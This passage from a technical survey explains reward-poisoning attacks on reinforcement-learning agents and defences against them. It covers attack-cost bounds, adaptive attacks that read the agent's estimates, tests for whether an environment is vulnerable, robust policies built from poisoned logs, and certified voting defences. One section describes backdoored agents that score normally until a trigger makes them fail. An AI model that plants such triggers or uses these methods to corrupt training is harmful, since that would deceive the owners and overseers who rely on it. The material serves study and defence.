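Zhang and colleagues study adaptive attacks in which the attacker can raise or lower the reward by at most Δ at each step. For environments with many states, they derive lower and upper bounds on the Δ an attacker needs. The learner uses Q-learning. It keeps a table with an estimated return for each action in each state, and after each step it moves one entry towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

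The lower limit comes from a simple worst case. If the attacker adds the full Δ at every step for ever, each entry in the table rises by Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Δ/(1 − γ). No other sequence of changes can push an entry higher in the long run, and subtracting Δ at every step gives the matching lower bound. The gap between two actions can therefore close by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). An attacker whose target policy gives up the most in some state, compared with the best action there, has to overcome that largest gap. The attack is impossible if

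Δ < ½(1 − γ) × largest gap

Using the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions, instead of the largest, gives a stricter limit. If the reward changes stay below this limit, the learner ends up with the correct policy whatever the attacker does.

For the upper limit, Zhang and colleagues build an attack. They raise the table entry for each target action and lower the entries for its rivals, then work backwards to the rewards that would produce such a table. The changes stay within Δ, and the attack succeeds, if

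Δ > ½(1 + γ) × largest gap

The robot's gap is 0.2. If future rewards had no weight (γ = 0), both limits would be 0.1. With γ = 0.9, they are 0.01 and 0.19. A fixed change of just over 0.1 to each route is enough to redirect the robot, so the upper limit is too high here. The theorems don't settle whether a change between 0.01 and 0.1 could also be enough.

The ratio between the two limits is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99. For an agent that plans far ahead, the safety guarantee covers only very small changes. The guarantee also holds only if the learner's step size shrinks over time in a particular way, so it doesn't apply to the constant step sizes that engineers often use when the environment keeps changing.

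Based on the lower limit, Zhang and colleagues recommend designing the reward so that the best action is well ahead of the others. This works if something outside the owner's control fixes the attacker's limit. Multiplying the robot's rewards by ten raises the safe limit from 0.01 to 0.1, but the owner gains nothing if the attacker's possible changes also grow tenfold.

### Why watching the learner makes an attack faster

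Zhang and colleagues test their lower and upper limits on a chain of five states with a goal at the right-hand end. The reward is −0.1 for each move and 1 for reaching the goal, so the best policy is to go right everywhere. The target policy also goes right, except in the leftmost state, where the agent walks into the wall. The lower limit is 0.0069 and the upper limit is 0.132.

A non-adaptive attacker fixes the altered reward for each action in advance. With reward changes limited to Δ = 0.2, the agent's policy differed from the target on an average of 9,430 of 100,000 steps. An adaptive attacker reads the agent's table at every step and uses it to adjust the reward. With a limit of Δ = 1, the average was 30.4 steps. Because the limits differed, these two runs don't isolate the effect of adapting. A further experiment gave every attacker the same generous limit of 2 and varied the length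 of the chain from 3 to 12 states. As the chain got longer, the number of steps on which the policy differed from the target grew roughly exponentially under the non-adaptive attack and linearly under the adaptive one.

The difference comes from the leftmost state. An agent learns what to do there only by visiting it, and the target policy sends it the other way. Once the agent has learned to go right, it moves left only when it explores at random. At the exploration rate in these experiments, it moves left on one step in twenty. A non-adaptive attacker has to wait for a run of these moves to take the agent to the leftmost state, and each extra state in the chain multiplies the expected wait by about 19.

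An adaptive attacker can temporarily make going left attractive, teach the agent the wrong action once it reaches the wall, and then make going right attractive again. If there are several target states, the attacker starts with the one farthest from the agent's starting point, so that later training doesn't undo earlier training. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with this strategy, the number of steps is polynomial in the number of states in grid-like environments. Their bound still grows exponentially with the number of target states, so the result applies only when the attacker targets a few states.

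The speed of adaptive attacks also depends on large reward changes. When the limit on changes fell to 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones, although both still succeeded. Because 0.1 is below the theorem's upper limit of 0.132, this confirms that an attacker can succeed with less than the theorem requires. The practical lesson for an owner is to keep the learner's internal estimates private during training as well as to cap the rewards, because an attacker who cannot read the estimates cannot tell when to switch from luring the agent to teaching it.

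### A test based on total cost

The per-step limits leave the cases between them undecided, and they don't distinguish an attack with a small total change from one that alters every record. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues test whether an attacker can redirect the agent with a total change that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, as in the attack whose changes totaled 30.

The test covers linear environments, in which each action in each state has a list of d numbers, called features and written φ(s, a). The action's reward is a weighted sum of these features, φ(s, a) · θ, and the chances of reaching each next state are linear in the same features. An environment with a separate reward for every action is a special case, with one feature per action. Episodes have a fixed number of steps, and each step h has its own weights θₕ.

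The owner, playing the attacker, searches for false weights θ†ₕ that make the target policy look best by as wide a margin as possible:

maximise ε

subject to, for every step h and every state s that the target policy visits at that step:

1. Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every other action a
2. φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ

and, for every step h:

3. ‖θ†ₕ‖ ≤ √d

Q† is the expected return under the false weights. The first constraint requires the target action to have a higher Q† than every alternative, by at least ε. It applies only in states the target policy visits, because the attacker doesn't care what the agent would do in other states. The second keeps the reward for each target action at its true value, so the attacker changes no rewards while the agent follows the target policy. The third limits the size of the false weights, which also limits the size of any single change.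 The first two constraints are linear and the third is quadratic, so this is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently when there are finitely many states and actions.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that an attacker can redirect an agent with small total reward changes exactly when the largest achievable margin, ε*, is above zero. To show that a positive ε* is enough, they consider a no-regret learner, whose total loss, compared with always following the best policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Under the false rewards, the target policy is the best policy, and each departure from it loses at least ε*. The number of departures is therefore at most the total loss divided by ε*. The attacker changes rewards only when the learner departs from the target policy, and the size of each change is limited, so the total change also grows more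 slowly than the number of episodes.

Suppose the robot's total loss over 10,000 trips is at most 10, measured in the rewards it sees. If the attacker lowers A's reward from 1 to 0.7 and B's is 0.8, each trip by A loses 0.1, so the robot makes at most 100 of them and the attacker changes the rewards by at most 30 in total. If the attacker lowers A's reward to 0.3 instead, each trip by A loses 0.5, so the robot makes at most 20 of them and the total change is at most 14. An attacker who wants to minimise the total change may therefore prefer a wide margin between A and B, while one who wants to minimise the largest single change prefers the narrowest margin that works.

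For the other direction, suppose a learner follows the target policy almost all the time while the attacker's total changes stay small. The average change per visit to the target actions' rewards then shrinks towards zero, so the learner's estimates for those actions approach the truth. If the learner still prefers the target policy, there must be weights that match the truth on the target actions and also rank them first. The program searches for these weights, and if none exist, no attack with small total changes can make the learner follow the target policy almost all the time.

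### An environment that resists attack

An environment is intrinsically robust against a target policy if ε* is zero or negative. This protection comes from how the features link rewards to one another, so an ordinary learning algorithm is protected without a special defence.

Suppose a different robot judges routes by a single feature, such as the share of the trip on main roads. Route A has a feature value of 1 and route B has 0.5. The true weight is 0.8, so the rewards are 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. The attacker wants the robot to take B.

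The second constraint keeps B's reward at 0.4, so 0.5 × θ† = 0.4 and θ† must be 0.8. The same weight sets A's reward, so that stays at 0.8 too. The best margin the attacker can achieve is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the environment is robust.

Every trip by B with an unaltered reward also teaches this robot what A is worth. An attacker can report terrible results whenever the robot tries A, but the trips by B keep raising the weight again. The attacker can make B look better only by making the weight negative, so that main roads seem bad. B's reward would then have to appear negative too, which means changing it by more than 0.4 on nearly every trip. Over 10,000 trips, these changes add up to about 4,000, compared with 30 for the first robot.

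The first robot estimates each route separately, so the attacker can lower the estimate for A without changing the estimate for B. The best margin under the program is about 1.97. If the second robot also kept separate estimates, with the same true rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, it would be just as easy to redirect. Robustness depends on both the environment and the features the learner uses to describe it. An owner could make an agent more robust by giving it fewer features, but if those features can't represent the true rewards, the agent will make mistakes even with no attacker present.

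A small difference in the features can also remove the protection. Suppose route A has features (0.9, 0.4) and route B has (0.5, 0), with true weights (0.8, 0). The second feature has no effect on the true rewards, but it appears only on route A. The attacker can give it a large negative weight without changing B's reward, and the best margin becomes about +0.15.

In a vulnerable environment, where the margin is positive, every no-regret learner can be attacked with little reward tampering, but a negative margin, which marks an environment as robust, guarantees only that at least one standard learner resists. The proof of robustness uses a modified version of LSVI-UCB, an algorithm that fits a linear estimate of returns and adds a bonus for actions it has tried too rarely. The modified version penalises large weights more heavily as training goes on, and its total loss grows faster than the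 original's. An owner who uses another algorithm can't assume that the guarantee applies.

The result also applies to only one target policy at a time. Even if the robot cannot be taught to take B, it might still learn a third route that is nearly as bad. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the program to sets of similar targets, but only if all the targets in a set visit the same states. An owner has to test other targets one by one.

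The same paper also gives a two-stage attack for someone who doesn't know the environment exactly and has to estimate it while the agent trains. Under additional assumptions, including that the learner visits a sufficiently varied set of situations, the total tampering required grows with the number of episodes to the power ¾, which is slower than the number of episodes itself. Keeping the details of the environment secret therefore increases the tampering an attack requires but may not prevent one. If the test finds no attack using the estimated environment, another method might still succeed.

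### How well the test predicts real attacks

Most realistic tasks aren't linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used a neural network to learn features that make a task approximately linear, then ran the test on that approximation. They used standard research tasks. In Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner should go forwards, but the attacker wanted it to run backwards. In Mountain Car, the attacker wanted the car to climb the wrong hill. In Pendulum, the attacker wanted the agent to hold the pendulum out sideways instead of upright. In FrozenLake, which takes place on a small grid, the attacker wanted the agent to miss its goal.

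The learned features vary between training runs, so the same task was vulnerable in some runs and robust in others. The researchers collected 100 vulnerable and 100 robust versions of each task and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes. They checked whether the attacker's total changes levelled off, compared with a straight line fitted to the early part of training, and whether the agent ended up showing the target behaviour.

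| Task | Predicted vulnerable: changes levelled off | Predicted vulnerable: agent showed target behaviour | Predicted robust: changes did not level off | Predicted robust: agent did not show target behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The last column matters most to a defender. In 7 to 12 per cent of the versions that the test classified as robust, the agent showed the target behaviour anyway. Some of these may not strictly be successful attacks, because the checks were crude. In Mountain Car, for example, an agent counted as redirected if its average position was left of its starting point. Even so, a negative margin from a learned approximation is good evidence of safety, but not a guarantee.

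A more basic limit is that the test's result applies to an approximation of the original environment. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues obtained the versions they needed partly by stopping the feature learning early and adjusting its settings by hand, and the learned features become more alike as training converges. A finding of robustness could therefore come from features that describe the task poorly. They acknowledge that there may be no guarantee for the original environment, although they conclude that their test predicts attacks there accurately.

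They also measured how errors in the estimates affect the verdict, using artificial linear environments with 20 states and 5 actions. When the true margin was above 0.1 or below −0.1, random errors in the reward weights almost never changed the verdict, and agreement stayed at 98 per cent or higher. When the margin was closer to zero, agreement fell from 98 per cent without added errors to 73 per cent with moderate errors and 60 per cent with the largest. Errors in the transition probabilities changed no verdicts. Errors in the features often did, even when small, which fits the example of the robot's irrelevant second feature. An owner should treat a margin near zero as undecided, and repeat the test with features from several training runs before relying on the verdict.

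### Normal performance does not prove integrity

Testing the trained agent doesn't replace these calculations. An agent can perform as well as expected with an unsound reward if the target policy differs from the normal one only in situations the test doesn't include. Security researchers call this a backdoor. The agent behaves normally until a particular input, called the trigger, appears.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, produced such agents by altering only the rewards used in training. In one task, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to move forwards without falling. An agent trained on true rewards scored 3,486 without the trigger and 3,449 with it, so the trigger had little effect on its own. An agent trained on altered rewards scored 3,410 without the trigger, 2.18 per cent less than the first agent. With the trigger, it scored 610, which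 was 82.31 per cent less than the first agent scored under the same conditions. For Walker2D, a two-legged version of the task, the corresponding losses were 4.59 and 71.27 per cent.

A loss of 2 per cent is easy to attribute to chance in training, so an acceptance test based on average return would probably pass the altered Hopper agent. But the researchers tried six strengths of attack on Hopper, and 2.18 per cent was the smallest loss. The other five reduced ordinary performance by 6 to 23 per cent, which a careful owner might notice. Each result comes from only five repetitions.

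Looking for suspicious rewards near the harmful behaviour may not help much either. In a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, the method spread small reward changes over many ordinary states, and its changes in the triggered states were less than half the size of those made by three simpler attacks. Under all four attacks, the agent's scores stayed nearly normal until the trigger appeared.

The attacker in this study needs access to the agent's stored training experience, and an owner can restrict that access. The harmful behaviour was also crude. Making a robot fall over is much easier than making it carry out a different task, which the researchers left for future work.

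The quadratic program alone does not remove this blind spot, because its margin covers only the states that the target policy visits in the owner's model, so the test misses any trigger that the model leaves out. A rollout test or a reward distance computed on ordinary trajectories also misses triggers that those trajectories leave out, as with the planted Mirage reward. To find a backdoor, the owner has to examine rare states deliberately. The alternative is to prevent one by controlling who can write to the training data.

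## Choosing a policy when the recorded rewards may be poisoned

An owner who now guards the training data may still have recorded rewards that someone altered earlier. Without a clean copy, the owner has to choose a policy using rewards that may be false. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023) show in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible leaves a pattern that an agent can use to limit the damage.

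### The trace of a cheap attack

Their attacker knows the environment and looks for the smallest change to the reward function that makes the target policy the best by a fixed margin. They measure the margin in score, which is the return multiplied by 1 − γ. For the delivery robot, the score is the average reward per trip.

As in the attack on a stored log, each serious rival then trails by exactly the margin. Suppose the robot also has a route C worth 0.2. The attacker can put B ahead by 0.1 with the smallest Euclidean change by turning (1.0, 0.8, 0.2) into (0.85, 0.95, 0.2). A now trails B by exactly 0.1. C was already more than 0.1 behind B, so the attacker leaves its reward unchanged, and it trails by 0.75.

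A defender who sees only the recorded rewards can infer how an attacker would have changed them. If there was an attack, its target must be B, the route with the highest recorded reward. The attacker must have lowered A and raised B by the same amount, because that closes the gap with the smallest change to the rewards, measured by Euclidean distance. The true rewards are therefore 0.85 + α for A and 0.95 − α for B, where α is zero or more. In this example α is 0.15, but the defender cannot know this. As far as the defender can tell, α could be 0, which would mean the rewards were never altered.

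In larger environments, the rivals to check are the target policy's neighbours. A neighbour follows the target policy everywhere except in one state, where it takes a different action. Let n run over the neighbours whose recorded score trails the target's by exactly the margin. Banihashem and colleagues prove that a reward function R could have led to the recorded one, R̂, exactly when

R = R̂ + Σₙ αₙ (dₙ − d†), with every αₙ ≥ 0

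Here dₙ is the neighbour's occupancy measure and d† is the target policy's. For the robot, dₙ − d† is +1 on A and −1 on B, which recovers 0.85 + α and 0.95 − α.

### Maximising the worst case

The agent then chooses the policy whose lowest score, over all the plausible reward functions, is as high as possible. This looks like a hard problem because there are infinitely many candidates, but it reduces to a linear program over occupancy measures d:

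maximise Σ d(s, a) R̂(s, a)

subject to:

1. Σ d(s, a) [dₙ(s, a) − d†(s, a)] ≥ 0 for every near-tied neighbour n
2. Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ)σ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′) for every state s
3. d(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

σ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of reaching s after taking action a′ in state s′. The last two constraints ensure that some real policy produces the frequencies in d. To turn the solution into a policy, the agent takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) divided by the total for that state.

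The first constraint guarantees that a policy's true score is at least its recorded score. The true score equals the recorded score plus the sum, over the near-tied neighbours, of αₙ times the left-hand side of that constraint. Neither factor can be negative, so the sum can't be either. The owner can therefore compute this lower bound from the poisoned data without knowing the true rewards.

The first constraint requires the robot with two routes to take A at least as often as B. B has the higher recorded reward, so the robot does best by splitting its trips evenly.

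| Policy | Score if the rewards are genuine | True score if they were (1.0, 0.8) | Worst score over all plausible rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B (no defence) | 0.95 | 0.80 | No lower limit |
| Even split (the defence) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Always A | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Under attack, the defended robot earns a true reward of 0.90 per trip, compared with 0.80 without the defence and a maximum of 1.00. If nobody attacked, the defence lowers the reward from 0.95 to 0.90 per trip.

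The even split suits an owner who cannot say how likely an attack is. Suppose the rewards are either genuine or poisoned by the attack in the table. If the chance of an attack is below one in three, always taking B has the highest expected score, and above one in three, always taking A does. The split never beats the better of these two policies. Banihashem and colleagues suggest using this kind of prior knowledge in future work, since it could rule out some candidate rewards.

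When more actions have nearly tied recorded rewards, the agent splits its choices among more of them. In a one-state example with seven actions, the attack affects three, whose true rewards are 10, 9 and 3. To make the agent take the worst of these, the attacker changes the recorded rewards to 7, 7 and 8, using a margin of 1. The defended agent takes each of the three a third of the time and scores about 7.3, while an undefended agent scores 3.

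### Setting a limit on the margin

The agent only needs to know an upper limit on the attacker's margin. It uses the recorded rewards to find the smallest gap between the target policy and any neighbouring policy. If that gap is within the limit, the agent uses it as the margin and solves the linear program. Otherwise it treats the data as clean.

If the limit is too low, the defence does nothing. With a limit of 0.05, the robot would treat a gap of 0.1 as a sign that nobody had attacked and always take B. A high limit makes the agent hedge even when the gap is genuine. In one-state problems like the robot's, the loss from needless hedging is always smaller than the limit, so the owner can choose the limit by deciding how much reward to risk.

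An attacker who can guess the limit can get round it by changing the rewards more. Against a limit of 0.2, the attacker could use a margin of 0.3 and report (0.75, 1.05). This raises the Euclidean size of the attack from 0.21 to 0.35, and the robot goes back to taking B every time. Banihashem and colleagues do not work out how the attacker should choose the margin and the defender the limit when each is responding to the other.

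### Experiments with and without noise

The first test is a chain of four states in which the agent moves left or right. One move in ten does not go as intended. The reward is 0.5 in each of the two middle states, −0.5 at the right-hand end and −2.5 at the left-hand end, so the best policy is to move back and forth between the middle states. The attacker wants the agent to move right in every state.

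| Policy | Score under the true rewards | Score under the poisoned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Attacker's target policy | −0.42 | 0.11 |
| Defence policy | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The defence recovers 0.45 of the 0.76 in score that the attack would have removed. Its policy differs from the target policy only in the third state, where it turns back with probability 0.94. The caption for these results swaps the target policy's two scores in both the journal version and the preprint (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021). The table's scores must be the correct ones, because the target policy is by construction the best one under the poisoned rewards.

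Banihashem and colleagues also used a navigation task with nine states and a grid with 18. The target policy scored −0.26 in the navigation task, where the best policy scored 0.45, and −1.75 in the grid, where the best policy scored −0.70. The researchers varied both the attacker's margin and the defender's limit from 0.1 to 0.9. The defence clearly beat the target policy whenever the limit was at least as large as the margin.

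Real records contain noise, which could hide exact ties. The researchers therefore added random noise to the rewards, before the attack in one experiment and after it in another, and averaged 100 runs at each noise level. The defence still beat the target policy on average in both experiments, but noise added after the attack did more harm because it breaks the exact ties the attack leaves. When the noise is added first, the attacker works from the noisy rewards and still leaves exact ties.

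In the example with seven actions, suppose noise changes one recorded reward from 7 to 7.02. The smallest gap is now 0.98, and only one action has it. The agent splits its choices between that action and the target, so its true score is 6.5 instead of 7.3. Counting gaps as equal when they differ by up to 0.1 would fix this, and a looser tolerance helped in the noisy experiments. But a looser tolerance can also lower the score when there is no noise, because it makes some genuine gaps look like traces of an attack.

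The calculation is quick for small problems, taking about 1.8 seconds on a laptop for a chain of 100 states. It needs a table of every state and action, and an accurate model of where each action leads. It also requires that every policy sometimes visits every state. Nobody has shown that it works with neural networks, although the researchers expect the general approach to carry over.

### When the defence makes things worse

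The floor on the defended agent's score does not mean that it always beats the attacker's target policy. The preprint compares the two directly. For one-state problems, with all losses measured against the best policy, it proves that

defended loss ≤ max{c, ½(undefended loss + margin) + c − margin}

where c is the recorded score that the agent gives up by hedging. The robot has an undefended loss of 0.2, a margin of 0.1 and c = 0.05, so the bound is 0.10, exactly what the robot loses. A similar bound holds in larger environments if changing one action barely alters how often the agent visits each state.

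The defence can fail when one action has a large effect on where the agent goes next. Suppose the robot serves several depots, and a different turn at one of them would bring it more often to a second depot, where it still takes the attacker's preferred road. The formula for plausible rewards then raises the reward of that road too, so the target policy may gain more from the correction than the defence policy does. The preprint proves that whenever this happens for some near-tied neighbour, there are plausible true rewards under which the defended agent is worse than the target policy by an arbitrarily large amount. The defended agent still scores at least what the records show, and it falls behind only because the attacker's policy happens to be very good under those rewards.

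A wrong assumption about the attacker is more dangerous, because the policy can then earn less than its guaranteed floor. Suppose the log holds 950 trips by A and 50 by B, and the attacker minimises the Euclidean change over all the records instead of over the two rewards. Shifting B's average then takes a smaller change than shifting A's, because B has fewer records, and the averages become 0.985 for A and 1.085 for B. The even split appears to guarantee 1.035 but actually earns 0.90, which is still more than the 0.80 an undefended robot earns.

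An attacker who doesn't try to keep the changes small can do more damage. If the true rewards for A, B and C are (1.0, 0.8, 0.2), the attacker could report (0.3, 0.95, 0.85). A now looks worst, and C is close enough to B to suggest that an attack created the near-tie. The defended robot splits its trips between B and C and earns a true average of 0.50, less than the 0.8 it would have earned by trusting the records and always choosing B. A very small gap is therefore weak evidence about which option is best when the attacker may know which defence the owner uses.

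Banihashem and colleagues work out which assumptions about cost are strong enough:

| What the agent knows about the attacker's cost | Is there a floor on the true score? | Is the best policy easy to compute? |
|---|---|---|
| It is the Euclidean change | Yes | Yes |
| It is the total change | Yes | Yes |
| It is the largest single change | Not for some recorded rewards | No, NP-hard |
| It is a standard norm other than the largest change, but the agent doesn't know which | Yes | No, NP-hard |
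| It could be anything | No | Does not apply |

If the agent does not know which norm the attacker used, it can still fall back on any policy that never takes the target action, because such a policy's true score is at least as high as its recorded one. For the robot this means always taking A, which guarantees a true score of at least 0.85. Another policy might guarantee a higher score, and if the data was clean all along, the owner loses 0.10 a trip by using the fallback, instead of 0.05.

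### Planning for the strongest possible attacker

In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) object that a victim can't realistically know the attacker's exact algorithm. They argue that defences built for one attack start a cat-and-mouse game, since the attacker can respond with a new attack. They also describe the defence of Banihashem and colleagues as inefficient to compute. This is true when the cost measure is unknown, but the Euclidean linear program can be solved efficiently.

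Their alternative is a Stackelberg game, in which the agent first commits to a policy and the attacker then chooses the best attack on it. While the agent is running, the attacker can interfere with the true state, what the agent observes, the action it takes and the reward it receives. The owner has to specify which changes to each are possible, because no policy could withstand an attacker without limits.

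Suppose route A passes an unguarded yard where someone can divert the robot onto a road worth 0.2, while route B is worth 0.8 and nobody can interfere with it. Under the most damaging attack, A is worth only 0.2, so the robot should take B regardless of how the attacker chooses when to strike.

When a task has several steps, the agent can work backwards from the last one. In each state, it calculates the attacker's best response to each action and the value the agent would then receive, and picks the action with the highest value. It uses those values to solve the previous step, and repeats this until it reaches the first. McMahan and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time if the task has a fixed length, rewards take finitely many values and the attacker cannot falsify the agent's observations.

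The general problem is hard because the agent's observations may be false. An agent that can't trust what it sees has to plan without knowing its own state, which is NP-hard even against a single fixed attack. The problem stays hard even if the agent accepts an approximately optimal defence, and even if both sides can use only policies that ignore the past.

The paper illustrates the method on a 10 × 10 grid with lava. The agent has 20 steps to reach the far corner. It receives 1 for each step there and loses 20 for each step into lava. The best ordinary policy has a value of 3. An attacker who could interfere only in two unmonitored areas reduced this value to −100 by falsifying observations, to 0 by moving the agent and to −160 by changing its actions. The defended agent took a path between the two areas and kept the value of 3. This case was favourable because a safe path of the same length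 existed and the agent knew where the unmonitored areas were.

The game also counts the rewards the agent receives after any tampering, but an owner worried about a falsified log cares about the true rewards. The method suits a robot that someone may divert on the road better than one whose past rewards someone has rewritten.

### Training against simulated attackers

Another approach is to train an agent on poisoned rewards until it learns to cope with them. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* applies this to a transformer. In a new task, the transformer chooses each action from a record of its earlier actions and rewards, with no further training. An attacker can therefore mislead it after training by altering the rewards in that record.

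The method, AT-DPT, trains the agent and its attackers together over repeated rounds, so that each side adapts to the other. In each of 200 practice tasks, a separate attacker learns to lower the agent's true reward and is penalized for exceeding its budget. The trainer supplies the action that is truly best, and the agent learns to predict it from the corrupted record.

In the main test, the agent has 500 attempts to choose among five options whose average rewards it does not know. An attacker alters the reward on 40 per cent of attempts. The table shows regret, the true reward lost compared with always choosing the best option, so lower is better. In the first column, each method faces an attacker trained specifically against it.

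| Method | Attacker trained against it | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Same transformer without attack training | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard method | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| A robust method that discards extreme rewards | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

AT-DPT performs much better than the other methods against a trained attacker and slightly worse than them under random corruption. It also does worse than Thompson sampling when there is no attack, so protection again means giving up some performance.

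The protection depends heavily on which attackers the agent was trained against. When attackers adapted to the agent's behaviour during the task, regret rose to 88.1 for an agent trained against fixed attackers, compared with 37.1 for one trained against adaptive attackers. Without an attack, however, the agent trained against adaptive attackers had the higher regret, at 21.3 compared with 13.8. In a small grid with two goals, training against attacks also lowered the average reward without an attack from 306.8 to 267.4.

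The training also needs clean practice tasks with known best actions. Replacing 30 per cent of those actions with the second-best option raised regret under attack from 24.2 to 41.2. The researchers have not proved that the training settles on a stable solution, so an owner has test results but no guaranteed minimum performance.

### Splitting the log and taking a vote

Drivers who falsify their own trips can change them as much as they like but can't alter anyone else's, so the defender has to measure the attack by the number of altered trajectories rather than the size of each change.

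*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides the log into separate parts and trains one policy on each. A fixed formula assigns each trajectory to a part using only that trajectory's content, so altering one trajectory cannot move others to a different part. The policies then vote, and the agent takes the action with the most votes. Adding or removing a trajectory affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

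Suppose 50 policies vote on the robot's next trip, with 31 for A, 12 for B and 7 for C. Each vote that an attacker moves from A to B narrows the gap of 19 by two. After nine moves A leads by 22 to 21, and after ten B leads by 22 to 21. The certified number is the gap divided by two and rounded down:

⌊(31 − 12)/2⌋ = 9

If the rule for breaking ties favours B, the defender first subtracts one from the gap, and the answer is still nine. An attacker can therefore add or remove up to nine trajectories without changing the result of the vote. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because it removes the old one from its part and may add the new one to another, so nine changes cover only four replacements. The calculation also works on a log that is already poisoned. If the clean log differs from it by no more than nine changes, the clean log would have led to the same action.

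The certificate shows only that a few trajectories did not determine the choice of A, not that A is the better route. It also gives no protection against small changes to every record. The attack that turns (1.0, 0.8) into (0.85, 0.95) throughout the log would make all 50 policies vote for B.

Voting works less well in states where the policies disagree. Wu and colleagues sometimes add up votes over several recent states, assuming that the right action seldom changes from one moment to the next. In their example, six policies split three to three, so a single altered vote can change the action. Over the last seven states, the count is 36 to 6, which tolerates two changes. Adding up votes helped in Freeway, an Atari game in which the player mostly walks straight ahead. In Breakout, where the paddle keeps changing direction, it cut the average score from 60 to 15.

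Splitting the data can lower scores even when nobody attacks, because each policy learns from less of it. With 50 parts and ordinary voting, the average score fell from 12.0 to 11.0 in Freeway and from 98 to 60 in Breakout, though Breakout scores varied greatly between runs. Scores did not fall in a driving simulation. The certificates were small compared with the logs. Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies tolerates at most 25 changes, which is 0.02 per cent of the 121,892 trajectories in the Freeway log.

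Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the split with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise during training so that no record can have much influence on the result. If a limited number of changes can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most eᶜ, apart from a small failure probability δ, then

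poisoned return ≥ e⁻ᶜ (clean return − bδ)

where b is the highest possible return and returns cannot be negative. With c = 0.5 and a negligible δ, a robot with a clean return of 9 keeps at least 5.5. Unlike the COPA certificates for total reward, this one also works when actions have uncertain outcomes or vary continuously, like steering angles.

Liu and colleagues report that their method guarantees at least half the original performance in Freeway with 7.17 per cent of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008 per cent for COPA. The difference is smaller when counted in trajectories. Their Freeway log has 976 trajectories, so 7.17 per cent is about 70. The COPA figure makes sense only for a much larger log, such as the original one, where it is about ten trajectories, because 0.008 per cent of 976 is less than a tenth of one trajectory.

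A fairer comparison uses models with similar scores when there is no attack. At each step, the new method tolerated an average of 58.7 altered trajectories in Freeway, compared with 10.1 for COPA. The improvement in Breakout was slight, at 7.6 compared with 6.6. The noise had reduced the score without an attack from 20.1 to 16.6 in Freeway and from 385 to 321 in Breakout.

The same idea can protect training that many machines share. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the agents into groups and trains one policy per group. If the actions are discrete, the policies vote on which one to take. If the actions are continuous, the method takes the geometric median of the policies' proposed actions, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme proposals cannot move this point far.

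Voting may stop more attacks in practice than the certificates guarantee. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested a group of 20 language models that vote on each word or part of a word. The researchers manipulated 10 per cent of the preference data used for training. For one of the attack's targets, the success rate was 35.7 per cent against a single model and 1.49 per cent against the group.

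### Choosing a defence by what the owner knows

How the attacker gained access is usually the most useful thing to know, because it determines whether the owner should assume a limit on the size of the changes or on the number of altered trajectories.

| What the owner knows | Suitable choice | What it guarantees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker made the smallest Euclidean change to the reward function, with a margin below a known limit | The worst-case linear program | The true score is at least the recorded score | A planted near-tie can make it worse than no defence |
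| The attacker minimised some standard norm other than the largest change | Never take the target actions | The same, for that policy | Costs more if the data is clean |
| At most a few trajectories are false | Split the log and vote, or train with noise | The same action, or a minimum return | No use against small changes to every record |
| Where and how someone can interfere while the agent runs | Plan backwards against the best attack | The highest value possible under that attack | NP-hard if observations may be false |
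| What typical tasks and attacks look like | Train against simulated attackers | None | Unfamiliar attackers can defeat it |

An owner who knows none of these things can't get a guarantee from a better algorithm and would do better to re-measure a few rewards. If a dozen supervised trips via A averaged close to 1.0, the recorded 0.85 would probably be false, and the robot could then take A every day instead of every other day.

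## Inferring a reward from demonstrations that may be malicious

When an owner learns a reward from drivers' trips, the log contains only the routes the drivers took, so there are no reward values to re-measure. The harm from a malicious driver's false trips depends on how the method infers rewards from behaviour.

### Maximum entropy IRL

Some early IRL methods searched for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour scores higher than every alternative by a fixed margin. Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so there may be no sensible reward function that meets this condition.

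Maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, drops that demand. It describes each trajectory τ by a list of features φ(τ), such as the number of visits to each state, and averages them over all the demonstrations to get μ. Many patterns of behaviour share the same average. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability over trajectories as evenly as the averages allow and otherwise assumes as little as possible about the demonstrator:

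maximise −Σ p(τ) log p(τ)

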